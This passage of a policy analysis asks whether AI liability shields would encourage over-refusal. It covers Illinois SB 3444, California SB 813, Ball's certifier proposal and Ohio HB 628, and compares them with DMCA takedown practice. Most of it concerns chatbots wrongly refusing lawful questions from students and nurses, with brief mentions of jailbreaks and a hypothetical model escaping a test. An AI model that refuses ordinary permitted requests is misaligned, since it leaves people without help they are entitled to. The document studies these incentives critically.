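SB 3444's reference to "mitigations" is the most obvious way the bill could encourage refusals. Suppose a developer promises in its protocol that a model will refuse 99% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions before release. The model refuses only 97%, so engineers make it stricter. The developer has now followed its protocol, but the model also starts refusing students who ask how pesticides affect the nervous system. The bill requires the developer to explain how it measures the effectiveness of its mitigations against critical harms, but doesn't require it to measure wrongful refusals.

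But the developer chose the 99% figure itself. It could have promised 95%, or promised only to test the model and have senior staff review the results. A developer has good reason to promise less if breaking a promise might end its immunity. It could also promise to limit wrongful refusals, so that its engineers would have to protect the students too. The bill requires the developer to have followed the protocol before release, so making the model stricter afterward would do little to meet that condition.

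A recklessness finding is a more serious threat, since the developer cannot write that standard itself. Suppose its tests show that a model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen. If it released the model with no safeguards, a court could well find it reckless, and the transparency report would help prove what it knew. Blocking whole areas of biology would be a quick and easily documented response. Any wrongful refusals would then mostly affect biology students and vaccine researchers, even if the average rate across all users hardly changed.

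The test from the previous section gives a sense of how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shield fails, since the developer controls its own documents and recklessness is hard to prove. As before, each extra percentage point of refusals reduces expected damages by 2%. The shield then creates more pressure to refuse than ordinary liability only if each point lowers the chance of failure by more than

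0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019.

A one-percentage-point increase in refusals would have to cut the chance of failure from 5% to about 3.1%, removing more than a third of the remaining risk. Blocking blatant requests for help with a pathogen might do that, but turning away the students probably would not, since a court is unlikely to call a company reckless for explaining how pesticides work. The size of the possible disaster does not affect the comparison, because larger damages raise both sides of the formula equally.

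When a shield is very hard to lose, the developer has little reason to protect it by refusing more requests. Lawyers who overestimate the risk could still recommend broad refusals, and the chance of a recklessness finding might be well above 5% for a model with known dangerous abilities. SB 3444 would probably have reduced the pressure to refuse questions about weapons only slightly, because it left smaller attacks under ordinary liability.

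### The objection that the conditions were too weak

The public dispute over SB 3444 was about the opposite danger, that developers would take too little care. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Tolomia reported that company spokesperson Jamie Radice said OpenAI backed "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, also of OpenAI, testified for the bill and argued for a federal framework in place of inconsistent state rules. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described OpenAI's support as a notable change for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills.

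Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Fortune the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." "All" is an exaggeration, because the bill covers only harms above a high threshold and doesn't protect reckless developers. But it would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the worst disasters, and those are the claims most likely to succeed against a developer that was careless but not reckless.

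Two law professors made the criticism more specific in interviews for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, said that companies would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to the exclusion for intent and recklessness. Lior said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable for the harm whatever their state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused an AI disaster intentionally.

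The calculation above supports Weil. A developer that expects to pay only 5% of the damages saves less by refusing the student, but it also saves less by refusing an attacker or paying for better safeguards. The bill would have reduced over-refusal partly by weakening the incentive to prevent disasters. A developer that already published a protocol for California might have changed nothing to meet the conditions, yet become less careful because of the immunity.

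Supporters could reply that companies that test their models know the dangers, so they still face a real threat of liability for recklessness, and that federal testing would bring in outside experts. This reply is reasonable for a company that discovers a danger and ignores it, but not for one that carelessly fails to look. Excluding recklessness from the immunity might also discourage testing, because a company is harder to accuse of consciously ignoring a danger if it never tested for it.

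The reply is stronger for the RISE Act, under which developers would have to publish their system prompts and instructions to raters. Publishing these could change behavior even if nobody ever sued. SB 3444 requires only a high-level summary of the protocol. The RISE Act would also leave the professional and the hospital liable for many of the same injuries, so they would still have a financial reason to catch a wrong dose.

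OpenAI abandoned the Illinois shield within weeks. Niedermeyer said in written testimony in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony from the publication Transformer. Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill to help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people mistook its silence on the shield for approval. Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, later called its blanket support an oversight, according to a WIRED article reposted as Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The explanation is a little hard to accept, since immunity was the central provision of a short bill and Radice had praised the bill's approach without mentioning any exception.

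The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it.

### The law Illinois passed instead

Illinois legislators instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

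The Illinois statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no liability shield. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue under the act, but it preserves any rights they have under existing law, so a developer that passes its audit could still lose a negligence case.

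SB 315 therefore leaves in place most of the pressure to refuse that ordinary liability creates. Its penalties might add some, since a developer can incur them by breaking its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether companies meet their own standards. So a developer that promised very strict filters would have to deliver them. But it could again promise less, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company of this size.

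The enacted law leaves out a provision that might have had a much larger effect on refusals. Legislators first introduced the measure as SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, Munis reported. A developer facing that rule could have trained its chatbot to avoid any conversation about self-harm, including with teenagers looking for help.

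SB 315 has a clause that could protect some lawful answers. The developer's safety framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines to exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A developer therefore need not plan for the danger that its model will repeat a chemistry textbook. However, the clause limits only the duties in SB 315. If an attacker used the textbook answer, the victims could still sue for negligence, and the developer would have to persuade a court that providing the information was reasonable.

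## Immunity for certified developers in California SB 813

Under SB 3444, a developer would have written the safety protocol that earned its immunity. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have required a certificate from a state-approved private body. The effect on refusals would have depended on what that body measured. The body could have lost its approval over a harmful answer, but not over a wrongful refusal. Legislators removed the immunity before California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, but an Ohio bill with the same design keeps a strong form of it.

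### How certification would have worked

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney turned SB 813, a bill about occupational therapists' records, into an AI bill. That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), would have the state attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing models, dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deciding when an updated model needed a new certificate. The attorney general would judge the plan's rigor, the staff's qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan.

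A developer could then choose to apply to a certifier, which would check whether the developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The checks would cover the periods both before and after release. If a model stopped meeting the requirements, the certifier would have to decertify it.

A certificate would give the developer an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves negligence. In the poisoning case, the family would lose if the chatbot was certified when the relative died, unless they could show intentional misconduct. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 would protect the developer in that case. A judge could confirm a certificate as easily as a published document, so the case could end early.

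The defense also covered accidents and protected companies that deploy a model as well as those that develop one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

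### Ball's narrower proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a similar system with a narrower shield. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Fathom had a stake in the outcome, since it told the Senate committee that it was one of the few organizations qualified to become a certifier.

Ball's shield would cover only tort claims over other people's misuse of a model. A developer would stay liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, or if the developer broke civil rights or consumer protection statutes. It would lose the shield if it was reckless or deceitful, or if it was grossly negligent, meaning that it fell far below reasonable care. A government commission would license several competing certifiers, and each would audit the developers it certified once a year.

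Ball mainly argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of a phone swindle cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. Ball thinks statutes and regulation deal with such misuse better than lawsuits do, since no company could pay for everything people do with a technology this basic. Ball also doubts that requiring harm to be foreseeable would do much to protect a company that sells intelligence, because people use intelligence in everything they do.

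Ball also distrusts the way courts assign blame, since claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money. For example, Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran partly on an Anthropic model. If a business had used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Ball argues, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had contributed. Even successful suits are an expensive way to compensate people, since by the estimates Ball cites, only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. And judges and juries with no expertise in AI would end up writing the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them.

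The comparison with the phone company is weak because a phone company carries the swindler's words, whereas a chatbot writes the answer about opioids itself. Courts are also reluctant to blame one party for another's crime, which should limit a developer's liability more than Ball expects.

The argument about unpredictable courts is stronger and is relevant to refusals. Calfee and Craswell showed that a company may take too much care when it can't tell what a court will require. A certificate would largely settle that question before anyone was hurt. Ball was more concerned with keeping the American AI industry on course than with refusals, and mentioned "undue risk aversion" only in the conclusion, as one of several dangers facing any system of governance.

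Ball would also accept a weaker shield. One version fully protects the developer only if the harm stays below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the threshold, the developer gets either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. SB 3444, by contrast, gave immunity only for the largest disasters.

Ball's cap is better suited to reducing over-refusal. The developer would have less to fear from answering the nurse's question, which could lead to a few deaths at worst, but would still have good reason to refuse help with a pathogen. But as Ball acknowledges, the cap would be difficult to apply because a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any court had heard the case.

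Another variant replaces the immunity with a rebuttable presumption for every claim. Ball expects that some developers would then not bother to join.

### Why a certifier might demand more refusals

A certificate would weaken the developer's usual reason to refuse the nurse, but the developer might have to refuse more often to get and keep the certificate.

SB 813 allowed the attorney general to revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused "a significant harm", even if the certifier had done its job properly. Revocation could end the certifier's business. The bill had no penalty for a certifier whose developers refused too many lawful requests. If a model refused to answer a nurse's question, the developer might lose a subscription, but the certifier would lose nothing. The certifier's safest policy could well be to demand a lower rate of harmful answers every year.

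Ball's version is more lenient toward certifiers, because the commission would revoke a license only for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. But Ball also suggests that legislators could eventually judge certifiers by how often their developers' models cause injury or property damage. A certifier could lower that rate by requiring models to refuse more requests. Two of the safeguards Ball recommends, resistance to "jailbreaks" (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) and monitoring for illicit requests, could also lead to more blocked requests.

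The size of the effect would depend on how close a developer was to failing certification. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a certifier requires models to refuse 99% of a set of dangerous requests. As in the earlier example, the developer would expect to pay $100 million under ordinary liability, and each extra percentage point of lawful requests it refused would reduce that by $2 million.

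| Developer's position | Chance of losing the shield | Chance after one more point of refusals | Saving to the developer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary liability | no shield | no shield | $2.0 million |
| Passes the test easily | 5% | 4.9% | $0.2 million |
| Barely passes the test | 30% | 20% | $10.4 million |
| Passes easily, but is close to a limit on wrongful refusals | 5% | 7% | −$1.9 million |

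A developer that passes certification easily has very little reason to make its models refuse more. One that barely passes has about five times as much reason as it would under ordinary liability, because it could lose the whole shield. If the certifier kept raising the pass mark, more developers would be close to failing. They could respond by training their models to distinguish nurses' questions from poisoners', but adding a stricter filter would be quicker.

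In the last row, the certifier also measures refusals of lawful requests, and the developer loses money if its model refuses more often. SB 813 would have allowed certifiers to test for this. A certifier could have specialized in one part of the market, and one for medical chatbots might have tested whether they answered nurses' questions about doses. Hospitals would probably have valued that certificate more. But the test would have been voluntary, and a more permissive model would have slightly increased the certifier's own risk of losing its designation.

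Competition might restrain an overcautious certifier, because developers would choose which certifier to use. A developer that was losing customers over refusals could look for a certifier with more sensible tests. But a developer that wanted to spend less on safety could also shop around, and the Senate committee warned of a "race to the bottom".

Ball's answer is that if a certifier loses its license, every developer it certified loses immunity. Company A then has a reason to avoid a certifier that goes easy on company B. Company A would also have a reason to want company B's models to refuse more requests. Ball calls the measure a "blunt instrument". A government might hesitate to use it against a certifier with many clients, since much of the industry would lose protection over one company's failure. Fathom expected only a handful of organizations to qualify as certifiers in California,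 so a developer unhappy with its certifier might have had few alternatives.

### The objection that developers would stop taking care

The Senate committee's main objection was that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or to do more than the certifier asked. Companies that deployed a certified model might even avoid investigating it, because they would lose their immunity only for intentional misconduct. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity added that a developer would keep its protection while a certifier was decertifying it.

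Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, thought the shield was unnecessary because a developer can already tell a court that it followed a good industry standard. The group argued that injured people should not lose their claims because a developer followed a bad one.

A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that certifiers would hold companies to current best practice. Ball adds that certifiers would work to prevent harm. Supporters could also point out that developers need a reason to volunteer for audits.

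This reply is more convincing for Ball's plan than for SB 813. Suppose a developer discovers, two months after its annual audit, that a simple rephrasing gets its chatbot to help poisoners. Under Ball's plan, ignoring the problem could count as recklessness or gross negligence, so the developer would still have a strong reason to fix it. Under SB 813, the developer would probably have kept its immunity until the certifier found out and acted.

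Business groups opposed the bill too, although their members stood to gain immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that protected only developers. A claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The family in the poisoning case might have needed little more than an expert witness who criticized the chatbot's safeguards.

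Such a weak shield would do little to reduce refusals and could easily increase them. If it had a 90% chance of failing, it would remove only a tenth of the ordinary pressure to refuse. With the figures above, the shield would add pressure overall if each extra point of refusals cut the chance of failure by more than

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002,

or a fifth of a percentage point. But the developer would also care less about keeping it, since the whole shield would be worth only $10 million.

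### What replaced the California shield

The liability provision was gone by January 2026. The summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no legal protection for developers. It describes a new state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations", the new name for certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the revised system "lacks clear incentives".

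By June, the bill called for the commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for AI audits. The advanced standards would have covered a model's "efficacy" as well as its safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). An auditor could reasonably have marked down a medical chatbot that refused nurses' questions, because it would be failing at its purpose. Legislators removed the commission and its standards before the final vote.

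The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. It does not require developers to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that a qualifying audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Consumer Attorneys of California had said in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence.

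A developer in California therefore still faces close to ordinary liability. Its auditor has less reason to demand refusals than a certifier would have had under the 2025 bill. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and poor work when it decides whether to suspend an auditor, but the law does not list harm from an audited model as a ground for suspension.

Fathom promoted the same approach elsewhere. In May 2026 Connecticut legislators passed a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Fathom says companies whose models pass would get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. CBIA, a Connecticut business association, complained in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that this was not a "true legal safe harbor". A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and could check whether verified models refuse more lawful requests. Virginia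 has ordered a study of the approach. In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom welcomed as a plan for a national market of verifiers.

Only Ohio's bill keeps a strong shield. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a court would presume that the developer of a verified model was not liable for harm from any risk the verifier had checked. The family in the poisoning case would need "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than civil claimants usually face, that the developer did something on a specified list and that this caused the death. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier and failing to make a correction the verifier had ordered, but not ordinary negligence. A House committee held hearings in March 2026, and the Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very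 few lawsuits in the near term.

The Ohio bill could put considerable pressure on verifiers to demand refusals. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license if a verified model caused a material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent, although the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem first. Verifiers would set measurable targets for each risk and could tighten their requirements at any time. Changes would take effect as soon as the verifier notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object.

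If a poisoning made the news, a worried verifier could immediately order the developers it certifies to install stricter filters. A developer that declined would lose its verification, and that decision could help the next victim's family overcome the presumption.

But the bill also lets verifiers choose which risks to cover. A verifier for medical chatbots could include the risk that a patient dies because a model withheld dosing information. A developer whose chatbot refused nurses too often could then lose its protection.

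## The US copyright safe harbour and its takedown errors

Since 1998, Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act has protected online services from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they meet several conditions, above all removing material promptly after a complaint. The most detailed evidence on how this works comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), who interviewed companies on both sides and checked thousands of complaints by hand. They found that services honor many doubtful complaints, but it is much harder to say how much lawful material is removed as a result.

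### How section 512 works

Suppose a film critic posts a review with a 20-second clip on a blogging service. The clip is probably lawful, because fair use allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. The studio dislikes the review and sends the service a complaint.

The complaint must identify the film, say where the clip is and include a signature and contact details. The studio must also state that the complaint is accurate and that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. But it swears under penalty of perjury only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner.

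The service must then remove the clip "expeditiously". If it refuses, it can lose its protection and may have to defend the clip under ordinary copyright law. It could well win, but if it loses, a court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Even if the service is 99% sure that the complaint is baseless, a 1% chance of a $150,000 award is an expected cost of $1,500, far more than the service earns from one review.

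The critic can ask for the clip back by sending a counter-notice, which the service forwards to the studio along with the critic's name and address. If the studio doesn't sue within ten business days, the service can then restore the clip and keep its protection, provided it does so by the 14th business day. Because of this delay, most people who wanted a review of the new film will have read another one before the clip returns.

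Every service must also have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances. The statute doesn't define "repeat infringer". Most of the services Urban and colleagues interviewed count complaints as "strikes" and close an account that collects too many, and one suspends a user's posting rights after the second. The critic could therefore lose the whole blog because of complaints that no court has examined.

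The studio risks little by complaining. Anyone hurt by a complaint that knowingly misrepresents the facts can sue, but can recover only proven losses and legal costs. In *Lenz v. Universal*, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they complain. But the court asked only what the owner actually believed, so an honest belief may be enough even if it is unreasonable.

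Congress barred any reading of the statute that makes the safe harbor depend on monitoring, which supports the critic's argument. A service can keep its protection without searching its users' posts for infringement.

### Why hosts honor doubtful complaints

Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and six major senders of complaints. Most of the services said they removed material even when they doubted the complaint. Four removed everything named in a proper complaint. Another, which had a board to review borderline cases, said it was "betting the company" each time it rejected a complaint.

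This is what Balkin's theory of collateral censorship predicts, but some hosts resisted. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of its 21 takedown requests, and Reddit rejected 62% of its 176. Services with loyal communities and few complaints were generally the most willing to push back. Some said they would lose users if they gave in too easily, and many also felt a duty to protect their users' speech. But one service that sometimes asked complainants to withdraw weak complaints removed the material if the complainants refused.

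Counter-notices did little to correct mistakes. Only one of the services and copyright owners interviewed received more than a handful a year, and some services that handled thousands of complaints received none. One copyright owner sent Google nearly 9,000 complaints in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two followed administrative errors by the owner, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that the owner could not realistically sue.

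One possible explanation is that most complaints are correct. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, object that users who never send a counter-notice still had the chance to send one. They think the procedure favors infringers, because a copyright owner who receives a counter-notice must either file an expensive federal lawsuit or let the material return.

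But the services gave other reasons why users rarely send counter-notices. Users know little about copyright, find the complaints threatening and don't want to fight a media company's lawyers. Some are afraid to reveal their addresses. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had complained about their former wives' photos to find out where the women lived. And search engines don't have to tell a website's owner when they remove a link, so many people never learn that there is anything to contest. The small number of counter-notices is therefore weak evidence that removals are usually right.

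Urban and colleagues did not interview anyone whose material had been removed, and the companies they interviewed may have wanted to look careful. Schofield, one of the three researchers, acknowledged in a discussion recorded by Tushnet (2016) that the number of services was small, though the team had tried to make it representative.

### What the complaints contained

To check the complaints themselves, Urban and colleagues used Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the complaints they receive. Between May and October 2013, the archive collected requests to remove more than 108 million items, mostly links. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests, comparing the work each complainant claimed to own with the material at the link, if it was still available.

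They judged 28.4% of the requests questionable. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly didn't match the work, which suggests that the whole archive contains about 4.5 million such requests (between about 2 million and 7 million, allowing for sampling error). Software had apparently generated all the requests, and it often relied on titles. A complaint about the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one about HBO's series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Some companies were still reporting links to piracy sites that had closed many months earlier.

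Almost all of these requests concerned Google's main search engine, and more than two-thirds targeted file-sharing sites. The researchers therefore drew a second sample of 1,732 requests from about 33,000 sent to Google's image search. Most came from individuals and small businesses, and they often targeted blogs, social media and personal websites.

The researchers judged 70.2% of the image-search requests questionable. But one person in Sweden, whom they call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the sample. Miller mostly complained about allegedly defamatory or harassing posts, which section 512 doesn't cover. Without Miller's requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%. The table compares the remaining requests with the main sample. A request could raise more than one problem.

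| Reason for doubt | Main sample | Image search without Miller |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any reason | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Formal requirements, mostly unclear identification of the work or the material | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint apparently about something other than copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |

In another 6.1% of the image-search requests, the complainant appeared in the photograph but may not have owned the copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer. More than half of the possible fair uses were on news sites.

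Both shares could be too low. In 26% of the main sample, the material had disappeared before the reviewers could describe it, and they assumed such requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some complaints it had rejected, as well as requests to remove links it had already removed.

Miller's requests show how much one determined person can distort an average. An AI developer that counted complaints about its model could likewise mistake one person's campaign for a widespread problem.

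### How many removals were wrongful

A questionable complaint does not always lead to a removal. Google told the researchers that it had removed 58.8% of the image-search links that people complained about. Only 29.8% of the requests in the sample raised no obvious problem. If Google's removal rate applies to the sample, at least 49% of the removals followed a questionable complaint, because even granting every request without an obvious problem would account for only 29.8 of the 58.8 percentage points.

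Google's reviewers also let through some of Miller's requests. They rejected 41.2% of all image-search requests, but Miller sent 52.9%, so they must have granted more than a fifth of Miller's even if they rejected nobody else's. (This is approximate, because Google counted links and some requests contained several.)

Google, the main search engine, was less selective and reported granting 97.5% of requests overall. At that rate, it would have granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests in the main sample. Madigan and Hartline argue from the 97.5% figure that Google could usually find the material, so the complaints can't have been as unclear as the researchers suggest. That inference is reasonable for some of the complaints, but the figure also suggests that Google rarely rejected doubtful ones.

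A removal after a questionable complaint isn't necessarily wrongful, though. The film critic's clip might be too long for fair use, or a badly written complaint might point to a pirated film. Some of the posts that Miller complained about could have been unlawful for reasons unrelated to copyright. Even complaints that named the wrong work may often have targeted infringing material. In one, the British music industry's trade association alleged infringement of a song called "Change of Heart" but targeted a pirate-style download of a television episode with a similar title. Somebody other than the association probably had the right to have that file removed.

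Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren later studied complaints about Israeli websites. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society, in its list of research on over-removal, reports that 66% of the study's 9,890 links drew complaints about damage to reputation rather than copyright, mostly from one abusive complainant. But among the genuine copyright complaints, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful. The rest were uncertain.

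So the 28.4% figure is not the share of Google's removals that were wrongful, and it is an even worse estimate of the false-positive rate. That rate was probably tiny because Google's index was so large, although it could have been much higher for news sites that reprint photographs.

Madigan and Hartline, writing for an intellectual property center at George Mason University, also criticize the study's sample for leaving out sites that host users' posts, such as YouTube and Facebook. Removing a link from a search engine leaves the page itself online. They add that the study does not examine whether section 512 reduces piracy, and that remixes and cover versions are not automatically fair use.

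Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* objects to news reports that almost 30% of all takedown requests are problematic, because the archive behind that figure consists mostly of complaints to Google. It also objects to the study's funding, since Google had given money to the American Assembly, the Columbia University institute where Karaganis worked.

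The researchers had disclosed that gift and written that neither Google nor their other funder, the Sloan Foundation, had directed the work or seen the results before publication. They had also warned that their figures could not be extended to all complaints. In 2017 they published a detailed reply to their critics. The person who wrote the Stanford center's list calls the reply "very persuasive". That person had worked on removals at Google for years, and so knew the subject well but wasn't a neutral judge.

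The criticism of the headlines is fair, and so is the point about fair use. The funding is a weaker objection, partly because the results don't especially flatter Google, which seems to have granted most of the questionable requests. The small sample isn't a serious problem either, because a random sample of 1,826 requests gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, even for an archive of 108 million.

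The image-search figures are probably more relevant to AI developers. *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), from WILMap, a Stanford project that tracks laws on online services, suggests that small-scale copyright complaints have much in common with complaints about defamation or hate speech. People who complain about a chatbot would usually be individuals with a grievance, like Miller, and few would know the law.

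### Why some hosts installed filters

Google received 1,354 requests to remove search results between 2001 and 2008. The number rose steeply once copyright owners began using software to find infringement and write complaints. By August 2015, the Lumen archive contained requests to remove more than 900 million links. Techdirt's *Millions Upon Millions Of 'Takedown' Notices To Google* later described huge numbers of requests to remove links that weren't in Google's index. The volume of requests partly reflects how easy it has become to complain, though the film industry has cited it as proof of how much piracy there is.

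Most of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed still had people read the complaints, and nine of the 29 received fewer than 100 a year. But another nine, including some that dominated their markets, had automated the work or gone beyond what section 512 requires. Some gave priority to complaints from trusted copyright owners, and others let those owners delete material directly. One enforcement company could delete material directly from 18 file-hosting services.

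Some services also began blocking uploads before anyone complained about them. The simplest method computes a short code, called a hash, from a file that someone has already complained about, and blocks exact copies. Fingerprinting systems such as YouTube's Content ID can recognize a song even if someone has changed its pitch or cut off the beginning. Systems like these might block the film critic's clip before it appears, without any studio employee having to look at it.

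The law did not require these measures. The Ninth Circuit refused to make the video site Veoh prevent removed material from being posted again. But one service that filtered music and video told the researchers that section 512 left too much uncertainty and that the risk was "potentially catastrophic". Calfee and Craswell's analysis predicts that a company will do more than the law requires when it faces a large penalty and doesn't know exactly what a court will require. Other services installed filters because copyright owners threatened to sue them.

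Smaller services worried that courts would eventually expect everyone to filter because the largest companies did. They could not afford to, since interviewees put the cost of Content ID at tens of millions of dollars or more. An AI certifier that judged developers by "best practices" could create similar pressure. If one large developer installed a very strict filter, the certifier might come to expect one from the others.

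Filters aren't always worse for users. One service argued that filters could keep more material online, because copyright owners can leave a video up and collect its advertising revenue. Some owners had staff who deliberately allowed fan videos. But whether a video stayed up then depended on the owner's tolerance rather than on the law.

Filters also have trouble with context. If two people store the same song on the same service, one with a license and one without, the files are identical and a filter can't distinguish them. A chatbot's developer has the same problem when a nurse and someone planning a poisoning type the same question.

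### Whether takedowns make people post less

A takedown may also have a chilling effect, in which people stop posting lawful material because they fear another complaint. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society summarizes two studies that tried to measure this.

In 2019 Jon Penney published a survey in which 1,296 people imagined that they or a friend had received a notice that a service had removed their material after a copyright complaint. In response, 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 72% said they would be less likely to share things they had created. Only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they believed was wrong. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were noticeably less willing to do so.

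These answers are about a hypothetical event, and people often predict their own behavior badly. The Citizens and Technology Lab and Citizen Lab examined nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had actually received takedown requests. The accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterward, a statistically significant difference.

The two results can both be true, because Penney counted how many people expected to hold back, while the Twitter study measured how much people posted. If three-quarters of users cut back by about 4%, total posting would fall by roughly 3%. Still, the Twitter study is better evidence of what people do, and it suggests that the average effect is small.

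The tweet count doesn't establish how much lawful speech was lost. The researchers did not analyze what the tweets said, so some of the missing ones may have linked to pirated films, which the law is supposed to deter. The count would also barely change if a user avoided one controversial subject but posted almost as often as before.

A chatbot could have a similar effect. A nurse who gets a refusal, or a warning that their account may be closed, might stop asking about opioids. Tests that count refusals would miss this effect because they don't include the questions users stop asking.

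### What a complaint would be for an AI developer

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a takedown notice is a copyright complaint about a model's output. If a music publisher reports that a chatbot recites a song's lyrics, the publisher can identify the song and the prompt that produced them, but the developer has no stored copy to take down because the model generates each answer anew. The developer would have to retrain the model or filter its answers, and a crude filter might also block a critic who wanted to quote two lines.

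A complaint about misuse would be harder to deal with than a copyright complaint. The blogging service could respond to the studio by removing one clip and leaving every other review alone. But a security researcher might report that a certain phrasing gets the chatbot to help poisoners, and the developer would then have to change how the model answers a whole group of questions. One well-founded complaint could therefore lead to thousands of wrongful refusals. Such a change would be more like a filter that blocks future uploads than an ordinary takedown.

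False complaints might be less of a problem with chatbots. Competitors and people criticized online have obvious reasons to want a particular page removed, but few people would gain from stopping a chatbot from discussing opioid doses. The incentives are different when a chatbot talks about a named person. Someone like Miller could keep demanding that it stop repeating an accusation, whether or not it was true.

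An automated warning inside the company could also have the same effect as a complaint. If a developer's software flags a question as dangerous and an employee ignores the flag, a victim's lawyer may later cite the flag to argue that the developer knew about the risk. Urban and colleagues found that services removed material partly because a complaint gave them legal knowledge of it. A developer that feared being treated as having such knowledge might automatically refuse every flagged question, even if most of the flags were wrong.

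Unlike the owner of a website that Google has removed from its results, a wrongly refused user would see the refusal immediately. But a counter-notice that took ten business days would be useless to a nurse with a patient waiting. An appeal could help nurses who ask later if the developer used it to correct the model.

None of the AI shields described so far gives a developer immunity for promptly acting on an outsider's complaint. The RISE Act comes closest, since a complaint could reveal a new failure mode and start the 30-day deadline, but the developer would only have to update its documents. Section 512 is a much better guide to what might happen if legislators required developers to block whatever people complained about, because each refusal would then help preserve the shield, as each removal does for a host.

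## Experiments on hosts that receive false complaints

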